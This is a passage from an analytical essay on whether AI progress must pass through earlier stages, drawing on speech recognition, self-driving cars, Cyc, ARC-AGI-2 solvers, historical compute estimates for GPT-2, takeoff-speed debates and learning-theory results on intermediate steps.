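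The results were closer for streaming recognition, which produces text while someone is still talking. Rao, Sak and Prabhavalkar (2018), in *Exploring Architectures, Data and Units For Streaming End-to-End Speech Recognition*, built an end-to-end streaming system and compared it with Google's existing system. Its error rate was slightly higher on voice search (8.5 against 8.3 per cent) and slightly lower on dictation (5.2 against 5.4 per cent). They also found that pronunciation data, a product of the older pipeline, improved the model.

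End-to-end systems also had a reputation for needing huge amounts of data. The end-to-end system Deep Speech 2 had reached an error rate of 3.6 per cent on the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, but with 150 times as much training audio as that collection contains. *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition* (2018) describes a system whose only training audio was that collection. Its error rate started at 5.6 per cent, and a better language model reduced it to 4.1. Up to that point, the system received its audio as mel filterbanks, a hand-designed summary of how loud the sound is in different frequency bands. Letting the network learn its own summary from the raw audio reduced the error rate to 3.7 per cent, and a larger version of that part reduced it to 3.5, level with the best system based on hidden Markov models. In this case, removing a hand-built part improved the result, and the extra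 data was not essential.

*Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* reports that by 2021 end-to-end systems were more accurate than hybrid systems in both academic and industrial tests, although hybrids had benefited from decades of tuning for practical use. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) describes end-to-end models as the prominent approach. Developers still used transcribed recordings, which companies had often collected for earlier products. But people had made the transcripts, so a company with no earlier recogniser could have paid for the same work.

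### Driving

A modular driving system uses separate programs to detect lanes and other road users, predict where those road users will go, and plan what the car should do. Programmers traditionally wrote much of the planner by hand. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions.

People tried end-to-end driving long before it could work well. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University used a network with a single hidden layer to steer a van. In 2016 engineers at Nvidia trained a much larger network on about 70 hours of human driving and reported that it drove itself about 98 per cent of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey. Their formula counted each human takeover as six seconds of human driving, so 98 per cent meant one takeover every five minutes. The network only steered, and a person handled turns from one road to another. Both were early versions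 of the method, and no company was running a driverless taxi service with a modular system in 2016 either.

The London company Wayve started with end-to-end learning in 2017, without first building a conventional system. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Wayve has tested its software in hundreds of cities without first mapping the roads or writing code for local quirks. Tesla reached a similar design by replacing more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single network in early 2024, according to its release notes. By then, Tesla had sold many camera-equipped cars with the older software and could use video from them for training, so the new system benefited considerably from the earlier stage.

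Neither Wayve nor Tesla has caught up with Alphabet's Waymo, which carries paying passengers in about a dozen cities. Waymo also uses end-to-end AI, but combines it with hand-written rules and detailed maps. Uber began offering rides in Wayve's cars in London on 3 September 2026. Wayve (2026) calls the rides "supervised", and Lewis (2026), in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, notes that drivers remain on board. On the same day, Tesla began offering paid rides in a few driverless taxis in Austin. The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* describes this launch as restricted. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, reports that Wayve also has a contract to put its software into Mercedes-Benz cars within two years.

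Wayve may be behind Waymo because it started later, rather than because it skipped hand-written rules. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, eight years before Wayve existed. It opened its first paid service in December 2018, with drivers still in most of its cars, and Wayve also took about nine years to reach roughly the same point. Tesla spent years on hand-written planning and did not reach driverless service that way, which is another reason to doubt that skipping the rules put Wayve behind. The companies also differ in money, sensors and the cities they chose, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the rules.

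Waymo told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Guaranteeing safety takes more than good driving, because serious accidents are rare and a company needs evidence about situations its cars have hardly ever met. Engineers can inspect a rule to see what the car will do in such a situation, but a network is much harder to inspect. Eiichi Akashi, the technology chief of Nissan, which plans to use Wayve's system in Japan, calls the system the "most advanced" but finds it difficult to see how it makes decisions. Wayve's engineers reply that rules are least reliable in very unusual situations, because nobody can write a rule for a situation they did not foresee.

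A mathematical argument about how many examples learning requires also supports dividing the task into parts. Results on the road do not yet settle the question. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop but would not call either technology safer. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon thinks safe driverless operation across the United States is at least a decade away by any method. Even if Waymo is right that rules are needed, they run alongside its network in the finished car. They would therefore be a necessary part of the system, not a stage that every developer has to complete before starting on end-to-end learning.

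### Building general ability by hand

Cyc and AlexNot reverse the question. Their developers tried to get general abilities from hand-built parts and left out the learned network.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense. His staff wrote facts and rules in a formal logical language, and a reasoning program drew conclusions from them. For example, it could infer that Anna was not in Rome from the statements that she was in Paris and that nobody can be in two places at once. The collection grew to more than 20 million statements over the following decades. Cyc found some commercial and government uses, but it never came close to the range of things a large language model can do.

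Lenat intended Cyc to eventually learn by reading, although people often cite it as proof that a developer cannot skip learning. He thought that a computer could learn from books only after it had enough knowledge to understand them, so people had to enter that initial knowledge by hand. This hand-built stage turned out to be unnecessary for learning from text. Language models begin pretraining with no hand-entered facts and pick up a great deal of common sense from the text alone.

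Cyc's failure does not rule out the possibility that enough hand-written knowledge could produce general ability by itself, because Cyc is one project with one basic design. But it ran for about forty years with paid staff, so it is hard to call its method immature in the way that end-to-end speech recognition was in 2014.

AlexNot is much newer and smaller. Case and Danger built it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* to see how far a program could get without neural networks on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance.

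AlexNot searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It alters a population of candidate programs over many rounds, favouring those that describe the examples most compactly. Hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as movement and counting guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each.

Case and Danger describe this as on par with the top three entries in the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest on these puzzles. Those entries scored 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize, so AlexNot matched only the third. They also faced a different, private set of puzzles. The best systems of 2026 score far higher on every set:

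| System | Score (%) | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33 | Public |
| Symbolica's agent with Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 85.28 | Public |
| ARC Prize winner, 2025 | 24.0 | Private |
| ARC Prize winner, 2026 | 91.25 | Private |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2, November 2026 | 95.8 | Semi-private |

The most direct comparison is with Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), which used the same public puzzles. Public puzzles can end up in a language model's training data, which might inflate its score. Such exposure cannot explain the contest winner's score of 91.25 per cent, reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), because the organisers keep the contest puzzles private. The GPT-6.2 score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the set used for such scores as semi-private.

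*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading contest entries, which also works by writing programs. Several copies of an open language model write candidate programs and test them on the examples. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Both systems express a puzzle's rule as explicit code, but Frieder's relies on a pretrained model to suggest what to try. The pretrained model is probably the main reason for the gap in scores, though computing power must account for some of it. Frieder's system had four graphics processors for twelve hours, while AlexNot can finish all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on contest hardware.

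AlexNot did add something to a learned system, scoring 31.53 per cent on the leaderboard when combined with the neural network that won in 2025. The network alone had scored 24.0 per cent, but on a different set, the private puzzles, so the 7.5-point difference is only a rough guide to AlexNot's contribution. Faisal reports that a small network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, has since scored 35.69 per cent on the leaderboard.

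AlexNot is a first version by two people, so a longer search or more pattern-matchers might improve it considerably. Case and Danger would rather combine symbolic programs with networks than have the field return to purely symbolic programs. AlexNot contains no trained weights, but they did not skip the learning stages entirely, because Anthropic's Claude models helped with its code and the research behind it.

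## Did AI research have to pass through its earlier generations?

AI research has gone through successive generations of methods: hand-written rules, statistical models, small neural networks and then large language models. A translation team can switch to neural networks once they have worked elsewhere, but the field as a whole had nobody to borrow from. We can't rerun history without hand-written rules, but we can imagine trying to build a well-known language model at an earlier date and ask what would have prevented it.

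### GPT-2 on a 2005 supercomputer

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a news story for several paragraphs. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, worked out how long the fastest computer of 2005 would have needed to train it.

OpenAI did not publish the training compute, so Dynomight collected four estimates, from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and settled on 10²¹. The computer was BlueGene/L, which IBM built for $290 million for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. By November 2005 it could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which gives

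$$\frac{10^{21}}{2.8 \times 10^{14}\ \text{per second}} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 41\ \text{days}$$

No large training run keeps a machine at full speed, because the processors spend much of their time waiting for one another's results. At 30 per cent of full speed, the run takes about 138 days. It takes 26 days on the lowest estimate of GPT-2's compute and a little over eleven months on the highest, so speed alone would not have prevented it.

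Memory would not have prevented training GPT-2 on BlueGene/L either, though it would have made the programming harder. Training with Adam, the usual optimizer today, takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so GPT-2 needs 24 gigabytes before counting the intermediate results of each step. BlueGene/L had about 32 terabytes, split among 65,536 small computers with half a gigabyte each. Programmers would have had to divide the network across at least 48 of them and write the gradient calculations by hand, a task that free software now automates. Physicists were already dividing simulations across the machine's computers.

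A better objection is that there wasn't enough data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts. One reader of the essay doubts that anybody could have collected that much in 2005, and Reddit itself only opened that June. But in 2006 Google published counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text, well over a hundred times what GPT-2 was trained on. So Google had the text, although the computer was at a weapons laboratory.

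In 2005, nobody had the methods used to build GPT-2. It is a transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and it was trained with Adam, an optimizer from 2014. Finding such methods takes many trial runs. At 30 per cent of full speed, BlueGene/L would have needed almost four years to run a hundred trials at a tenth of GPT-2's compute, but two weeks at a thousandth. Whether GPT-2 could have been developed in 2005 therefore depends largely on whether researchers can find the right methods through small trials.

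### Why nobody tried

Large language models had not been invented in 2005, and Livermore cared about weapons, not AI. Dynomight accepts both points but thinks they only raise the question of why nobody invented the models or paid for a supercomputer to train them, when somebody could have.

The essay's own answer is that nobody knew there was anything worth reaching. When the United States decided in 1961 to land on the moon, engineers understood the physics of getting there and everyone could see that it would be a triumph. Language model researchers in 2000 did not know how to make their models much better, what that would cost, how long it would take or how good the result might be. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal published a neural language model in 2003, trained on about 14 million words of news, but had no particular reason to think that a model trained on hundreds of times as much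 text would write passable news stories.

So the field moved in small steps. Each promising result drew in some people and money, which led to more results, and cheaper computing sped up the cycle. On this account, the earlier generations mattered more because they gave people increasingly good reasons to continue than because later work was built on them.

In a thought experiment by Dynomight, civilisation collapses, and a thousand years later people have rebuilt the technology of 2005. They have forgotten everything about language models except that 10²¹ FLOPs is enough to train a useful statistical model on a huge amount of text. Dynomight considers it debatable whether they would build one with their 2005 computers or wait for those of 2018, but guesses that they would do it earlier than we did. The guess is plausible, since a government that spends $290 million on a computer for one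 purpose can spend as much on one for another purpose if it knows what it will get.

These people would not strictly have skipped the earlier generations, because they inherit some know-how from them, but that know-how is a single sentence, with no code, weights or data. If that is enough, the earlier generations mostly supplied evidence that the thing could work. A public demonstration supplies the same evidence, so Dynomight doubts that keeping a model's details secret does much for safety, writing that "the most dangerous thing is the demo". Real latecomers get far more than a sentence, since they can also read the published methods.

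The earlier generations also differ in what they contributed to later ones. GPT-2's training objective, predicting the next token, comes from statistical language modelling, which speech engineers had used since the 1970s. Nothing in GPT-2 clearly derives from hand-written rules. The statistical idea is also older than rule-based AI, since Claude Shannon was generating imitation English from letter and word frequencies in 1948.

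### Methods that pay off only at scale

The opposing view is that no earlier route existed, because researchers without large computers could not have told the good methods from the bad. The best evidence is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which compares the transformer with the LSTM, the leading network design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones.

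They trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, and tuned the learning rate for each. For each design they then fitted a curve of the form

$$L(C) = L_0 + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and L₀ (1.9 here) is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponent α sets how fast the rest shrinks. If two designs have the same α, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute at every loss. The transformer's α was larger, so its advantage grows. To bring the removable part of the loss down to 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. At the compute levels of 2017 the ratio was about 77.

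Building GPT-2 in 2005 with the methods of that year would therefore have been impractical. The LSTM already existed, but at a ratio of 77, training one to match GPT-2 would have taken BlueGene/L about 29 years at 30 per cent of full speed. The trend suggests an even larger ratio for a run of that size.

Somebody could have found the transformer earlier, using a single desktop computer. Its parts are matrix multiplications and weighted averages, which any programmer in 2005 could have written. Its 7.9-fold advantage over LSTMs appears in models trained with only 10¹⁵ FLOPs. A desktop computer doing a billion operations per second would have finished that training in 12 days, while an LSTM with matching performance would have taken three months.

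With a total loss of 5.3, the model would have given the right token a typical probability of half a per cent and written gibberish. Some of the 7.9 comes from improvements that researchers made to the transformer after 2017. A first attempt might have failed altogether, since Gundlach and colleagues found it "nearly impossible" to scale up a transformer with batches of more than 128 examples when they used plain stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimizer before Adam.

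A better example of a lesson that required large-scale experiments is how to divide compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 a team at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a bigger model. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that model and data should grow together. The first team was wrong partly because its experiments were small. The two rules give similar results at small scale but diverge as scale increases, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the newer rule improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

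An earlier estimate had put the total improvement in training methods between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold improvement at 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that came from the transformer and the new rule for dividing compute. At small scale, the improvements together came to less than 100-fold. An earlier researcher with a desktop computer would therefore have gained far less from knowing the methods of 2023 than one with the BlueGene/L supercomputer.

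The large figures are extrapolations from small models. Few researchers have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap, as better tuning did for the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for the research group Epoch AI, Henry Josephson (2025) describes how his team at the University of Chicago sorted algorithmic advances into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help in small models and continue to help in large ones. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, is an example. Compute-dependent advances help little or even do harm at small scale, and become useful only with a lot of compute. One example is multi-query attention, a way of saving memory in transformers, which seemed unremarkable in 2019 because researchers mostly tried it on small models, where memory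 was not a problem.

In a model of 165 million parameters, three compute-independent advances together produced a gain of about 3.5 times. Josephson estimates that the transformer produces a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, and that perhaps 99 per cent of all historical gains came from compute-dependent advances. But his team ran its experiments at a single model size, so it could not measure how gains change with size and instead classified advances based on which methods appear in published models. The transformer does not clearly belong in either category, because Gundlach's team measured a clear advantage for it in tiny models.

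Josephson also reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that scientists can extrapolate from small experiments and do not need a full-sized run to recognise a good idea. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments of leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, which would have been an enormous amount of compute a few years ago.

Even if the sceptics are right that nobody could have found the methods without the compute, it would not follow that the earlier generations of AI were necessary. Livermore bought BlueGene/L for weapons research, and the graphics chips that later trained neural networks were developed for video games. The field would have had to wait for this hardware, but it could have done so without building rule-based systems. The case for necessity is stronger for the generation just before large language models, because successes in image and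 speech recognition after 2012 persuaded companies to pay for chips and data centres built for AI.

### Does a worse version have to come first?

There is also a general argument that stages will appear even if nobody plans them. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. Scott Alexander argues informally in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that if you can build something cool now, you could probably have built something slightly less cool a little earlier.

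Christiano expects weaker AI systems to transform the economy before AI matches or exceeds people at most tasks. Specifically, he expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, went through the essay line by line in a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He grants that a worse version will nearly always exist if you look hard enough, but thinks it may not matter. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but the prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, added few new ideas to existing technology but still broke the trend in playing strength. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect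 on the world.

Christiano had anticipated the argument from chimpanzees in his essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas engineers are, so the usefulness of AI should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that this is a reason AI might develop differently from brains, but it doesn't show that AI will develop smoothly. AlphaGo is a weaker example than it looks, because it also used far more computing power than earlier Go programs.

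Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about how much the worse version accomplishes. Whether stages can be skipped depends more on whether the builders could have made the better version without it. The Wright brothers are an awkward example for Yudkowsky on this point, because their gliders had no practical use to anyone else, but the brothers learned from them how to control an aircraft. Christiano's argument doesn't show that the worse version is necessary, either. He predicts which version people will build first, given that many are trying and the worse version is worth having. Someone with enough money and confidence could still go straight to the better one.

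The hard part may be gaining enough confidence to fund the next model. Yudkowsky remarks that the version that counts is the one whose results lead a board to invest $100 million in scaling it up. That fits Dynomight's history quite well, since a model can be nearly useless to customers and still be the reason its successor gets funded.

Alexander's more recent essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), asks what would happen if large language models turned out to be the wrong route to human-level AI. He estimates the wait for a replacement with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within another t years is

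$$P(\text{ends within } t) = \frac{t}{a + t}$$

Setting the probability to one quarter gives t = a/3, so there is a 25 per cent chance of an equally large advance within a third of the time since the last one. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so that period is three years. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it is about five years.

He then argues that the new method would not have to start small. Researchers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the data centres needed for that now exist. Laboratories would try new methods when the old one stopped improving, and progress would resume roughly where it had left off. If so, the next transition could skip a generation of small models.

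The calculation is only as reliable as the rule behind it, and that rule isn't based on anything specific to AI. The second argument is more interesting, but while a new method could use existing chips, researchers would still have to find the right settings for it. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers took many years to learn how to scale transformers well, and another design might need similar effort. They also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, and a laboratory could easily discard such a method after a first trial.

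Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect slower progress. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, they describe progress as climbing a "ladder of generality" and hold that a great deal of innovation and adoption must happen before human-level AI. Both depend on people and institutions, so money alone cannot speed them up. This claim is about the speed of progress and is compatible with skipping a stage. The ladder metaphor is a poor guide to whether stages can be skipped, since climbers can skip rungs.

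### Animals before people

The boldest claim about stages is that AI has to reach the intelligence of simple animals before it can reach that of people. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic case for it in two 1991 papers. *Intelligence Without Reason* points out that human intelligence "did not suddenly leap onto the scene" but had precursors throughout our ancestry. *Intelligence without Representation* notes that life is about 3.5 billion years old, while humans in roughly their present form appeared about 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Brooks argues that perceiving and moving are probably the hard parts because they took nearly all of that time to evolve, and that reasoning may be fairly simple once they are in place.

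Brooks also had evidence from engineering. Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s, and its successors built a model of their surroundings, planned a route through it and then moved, extremely slowly. Their designers assumed that they should first solve the easy case, in which nothing else moves, and then extend the solution to a changing world. They never managed to extend it. Brooks concluded that they had started in the wrong place, and built insect-like robots that reacted directly to what they sensed. If he was right, a program that reasons about a tidy description of the world has skipped the real work of producing that description.

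The philosopher David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, replied that success with insect behaviour did not prove this was "the royal path" to higher abilities. He agreed that a creature can do a surprising amount without concepts. But when someone makes tea for guests, reflexes might handle the pouring, while knowing how many cups to put out requires thinking about people who are not yet in the room. Taking advice, predicting what others will do and recovering from an unfamiliar failure also require this kind of thinking, and adding more reflexes does not obviously lead to any of these abilities.

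Kirsh had another explanation for the timetable. Once people had language, they could store precise knowledge and pass it on, and culture changes much faster than genes. Human mental skills may have developed quickly for that reason, rather than because reasoning is easy for any creature that can already see and walk.

A second reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed that researchers study complete agents inside operating systems and databases. These are real environments, and experiments in them are cheaper than experiments with robots.

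Language models have since learned to write software and prove theorems, mostly from text and without any animal stage of their own. According to Brooks, Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that learning languages seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible", and recommended games and codebreaking instead. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he notes that he too failed to foresee language models, although he correctly predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023.

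Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, still defends the animals-first view. Global Advisors' *Quote* (2025), a consultancy's page of quotations, has him saying that AI will have to match cats and dogs before it can match people. He does not think size is the obstacle. In 2024 remarks in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he multiplies a cat's 800 million neurons by 2,000 connections each and gets 1.6 trillion, about the number of parameters in the largest language models of the time. Yet a cat understands the physical world and plans complicated movements, and the models did not. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he was still saying in 2026 that no machine could do what a house cat does.

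LeCun has a technical reason for the difference. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he was surprised that simple prediction works so well for text, after spending years trying it on video. A language has a finite number of words, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the details in a frame are unpredictable. He wants models that predict an abstract summary of what comes next and leave out the details. Brown University (2026) reports that he considers language models a dead end for human-level intelligence, and that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to pursue the alternative.

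Robotics gives him some support. Brooks expects the dexterity of humanoid robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. But if "human-level" means mathematics, programming and conversation, language models have already got very far without a cat's abilities. If it means everything a person can do, it includes climbing stairs and catching a ball. A machine would then need those skills to reach human level, but it could learn them last.

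A subtler version of the view is more plausible. In this version, language models inherited the animal stage through text, rather than skipping it, because the people who wrote the text have bodies. When somebody writes that a cup fell off the table and broke, their experience of seeing and handling objects has already shaped what they thought was worth mentioning. That would also help explain why text is so much easier to learn from than video, although it gives no reason to expect that a machine must itself pass through cat-level intelligence.

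## When can it be proved that learning needs intermediate steps?

Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods fail on certain small artificial tasks without intermediate steps. A stage in these proofs is an intermediate result, like a subtotal in a long sum. Sometimes the training data must contain these results, and sometimes the model only has to write them down itself before it answers. Nobody can prove that a machine must match a cat's abilities before it matches a person's, because neither set of abilities has an exact definition.

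### The parity of 20 hidden bits

Somebody secretly chooses 20 positions in a string of 100 bits. Each random string is labeled 1 if it has an odd number of ones in those positions and 0 if it has an even number. Computer scientists call this label the parity of the hidden bits. The learner sees strings with their labels and has to predict the label of a new string.

There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 positions out of 100. A learner can't find the right choice by improving its guess one position at a time, because nearly right guesses score no better than wrong ones. Even a guess with 19 of the 20 positions right agrees with the label only half the time, the same as a guess with none right, since the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

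Gradient descent relies on small improvements, so it stalls. Let χ_S(x) be the parity of the positions in a set S, written as +1 or −1, and let g(x) be the rate at which the network's output changes with one of its weights. If the loss is squared error, the labels affect the gradient only through the average of χ_S(x)g(x). On random strings, different parities are uncorrelated, which implies

$$\sum_{S} \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)\big]\Big)^2 \le \mathbb{E}\big[g(x)^2\big]$$

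The sum runs over all 5 × 10²⁰ candidates, so for a typical candidate, the signal from the labels is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the size of g. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds off at about one part in ten million, so rounding errors would be much larger than the signal.

Suppose the learner also sees the running parity. The first extra label is the first hidden bit, the second is the parity of the first two, and so on up to the final answer. Each label after the first depends on only two bits, the previous label and one new bit from the string. There are at most 100 candidates for the new bit, so the learner can find all 20 positions by testing at most 2,000 candidates. With only 100 candidates at a time, the bound above also allows a signal of about a tenth, which gradient descent can easily use.

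Whoever writes these labels must already know the hidden positions, however. The learner inherits most of the solution.

An old method from algebra solves the original task without any extra labels. Let w_j be 1 if position j is one of the hidden ones and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives an equation in the same 100 unknowns:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{100}x_{100} = y \pmod 2$$

Gaussian elimination solves simultaneous equations by adding them together to remove one unknown at a time. With 110 random examples, it finds the hidden positions more than 99.9 per cent of the time, in roughly a million simple operations. The intermediate labels are therefore necessary for gradient descent from ordinary starting weights, but not for the task itself.

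This escape depends on correct labels. If one label in ten is wrong, errors accumulate as elimination adds equations together, and the sum of 20 equations is right only 50.6 per cent of the time. At 100 bits a computer can still succeed by trying different batches of 100 examples, since about one batch in 38,000 has no wrong labels. At 1,000 bits it needs batches of 1,000 examples, and only about one in 10⁴⁶ has no wrong labels. Nobody knows an efficient method for the noisy task, and cryptographers have designed encryption schemes on the assumption that none exists.

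### Labels for every sub-task

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves a version of this contrast for neural networks. Its strings have d bits, half of which are hidden bits. It uses a tree of labels instead of a running parity. The labels give the parity of each pair of hidden bits, then of each group of four, and so on. A simple recurrent network, which reads and writes one symbol at a time, learns to write these labels in order and then the answer.

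In training, the network receives the correct earlier labels, but at test time it has to rely on its own. Its mistakes could therefore build up, but only modestly:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le \sum_t p_t$$

Here p_t is the error rate on label t when all the earlier labels are right. With 32 bits there are 15 labels, counting the answer, so if each p_t is 0.1 per cent, the answer is wrong at most 1.5 per cent of the time.

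With the labels, a wide enough network reaches an error rate of ε after a number of updates that grows roughly as (d/ε)². Without them, it does hardly better than guessing unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

The negative half of the theorem covers only full gradient descent, which uses all the data for every update. Wies and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parities efficiently without the labels if the network's starting weights are elaborately designed.

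Nobody trains ordinary networks from such weights, and in practice the gap is large. Wies and colleagues trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on parities of different lengths. With the intermediate labels, it learned the 32-bit task easily. Without them, it had learned nothing about the task after more than two million updates, although a laptop could solve it within minutes by checking all 601 million candidate subsets.

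Their more general theorem covers every function computable in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Such a computation can be broken into simple logical operations on a few bits each. If the training data include the result of every operation, a network can learn the function efficiently.

Without those results, some of these functions are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn, provided that standard assumptions in cryptography hold. Suppose a learner has to imitate a cipher without knowing its key. A good cipher's output looks random to anyone without the key, so examples of input and output don't help an efficient learner. Unless the cipher is weak, no trick like Gaussian elimination gets around this. But if the learner can see every intermediate bit inside the cipher, it only has to learn one small operation at a time.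 The result applies only to learners with limited computing time, because a learner with unlimited time could try every key.

The proof requires labels for every sub-task, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a few labels would give a similar advantage. They also don't say in general which tasks must be broken into sub-tasks and which a network can learn end to end.

### Proving that a modular car is safe

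Learning also requires examples, and the mathematical argument for building driving systems from separate parts is about how many are needed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) made this argument in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* while at Mobileye, a company that sells driver-assistance technology.

Suppose a car is allowed to fail in at most a fraction ε of situations, and a tester has to tell whether its failure rate is ε or 2ε. Even at the higher rate, the tester will see on average only one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples, so the test needs on the order of 1/ε examples. Training the system probably takes many more.

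A modular system can do better if an accident requires several parts to fail together. For example, the car might hit another vehicle only if the camera system misses it and the radar system misses it too. Call these failures z₁ to z_T. Suppose that each is at most c times as likely when the earlier ones have occurred as it is in general. Then

$$P(\text{all fail}) \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

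With three failures that each have a one-in-a-million probability, and c equal to 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. According to their formula, about 16 million examples in which no part fails would establish all three rates with 95 per cent confidence. Testing the whole system to the same standard would need around 10¹⁸ examples. The gap grows exponentially with the number of parts that have to fail together.

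Almost everything depends on c. Heavy rain might blind the camera and weaken the radar at the same time. To check that c is close to 1, a tester would have to collect the one-in-a-million cases in which the radar fails and count how often the camera fails too. That takes on the order of 10¹² examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua are more optimistic about one case, because vehicles in dangerous positions are close to the car and so are easier to detect than vehicles in general. They also assume that the car hardly ever fails when all its parts are working, which is equally hard to check at such low rates.

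The saving comes from independent failures, and modules are only one way to get them. A car with two end-to-end networks, one using cameras and one using radar, would have the same bound if either network could apply the brakes. The theorem is also about proving that a system is safe, so it supports Waymo's doubts about guaranteeing safety more than it supports the idea that a network cannot learn to drive without modules.

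### Learning from answers or from whole chains

A language model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, using the same network for every token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues study a simplified version of this process in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025). An unknown rule produces the next token from the text so far, and applying it T times produces a chain whose last token is the answer. In training, an end-to-end learner sees only prompts and answers, while a chain-of-thought learner also sees the whole chain. At test time, both have to predict only the answer.

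The number of examples needed depends on how varied the possible rules are. A common measure of this variety is the VC dimension, D, the size of the largest set of inputs to which the rules can assign zeros and ones in every possible combination. For every D and T, Joshi and colleagues construct a set of rules for which an end-to-end learner with fewer than DT/2 examples will probably get at least a quarter of its answers wrong. With whole chains, a number of examples proportional to D log T is enough.

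Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then removed the logarithm. They proved that if D is finite, a chain-of-thought learner needs at most

$$m \le \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples, where ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. The constant c depends on the set of rules but not on T. Longer chains don't require more examples because each chain contains T instances of the same rule at work.

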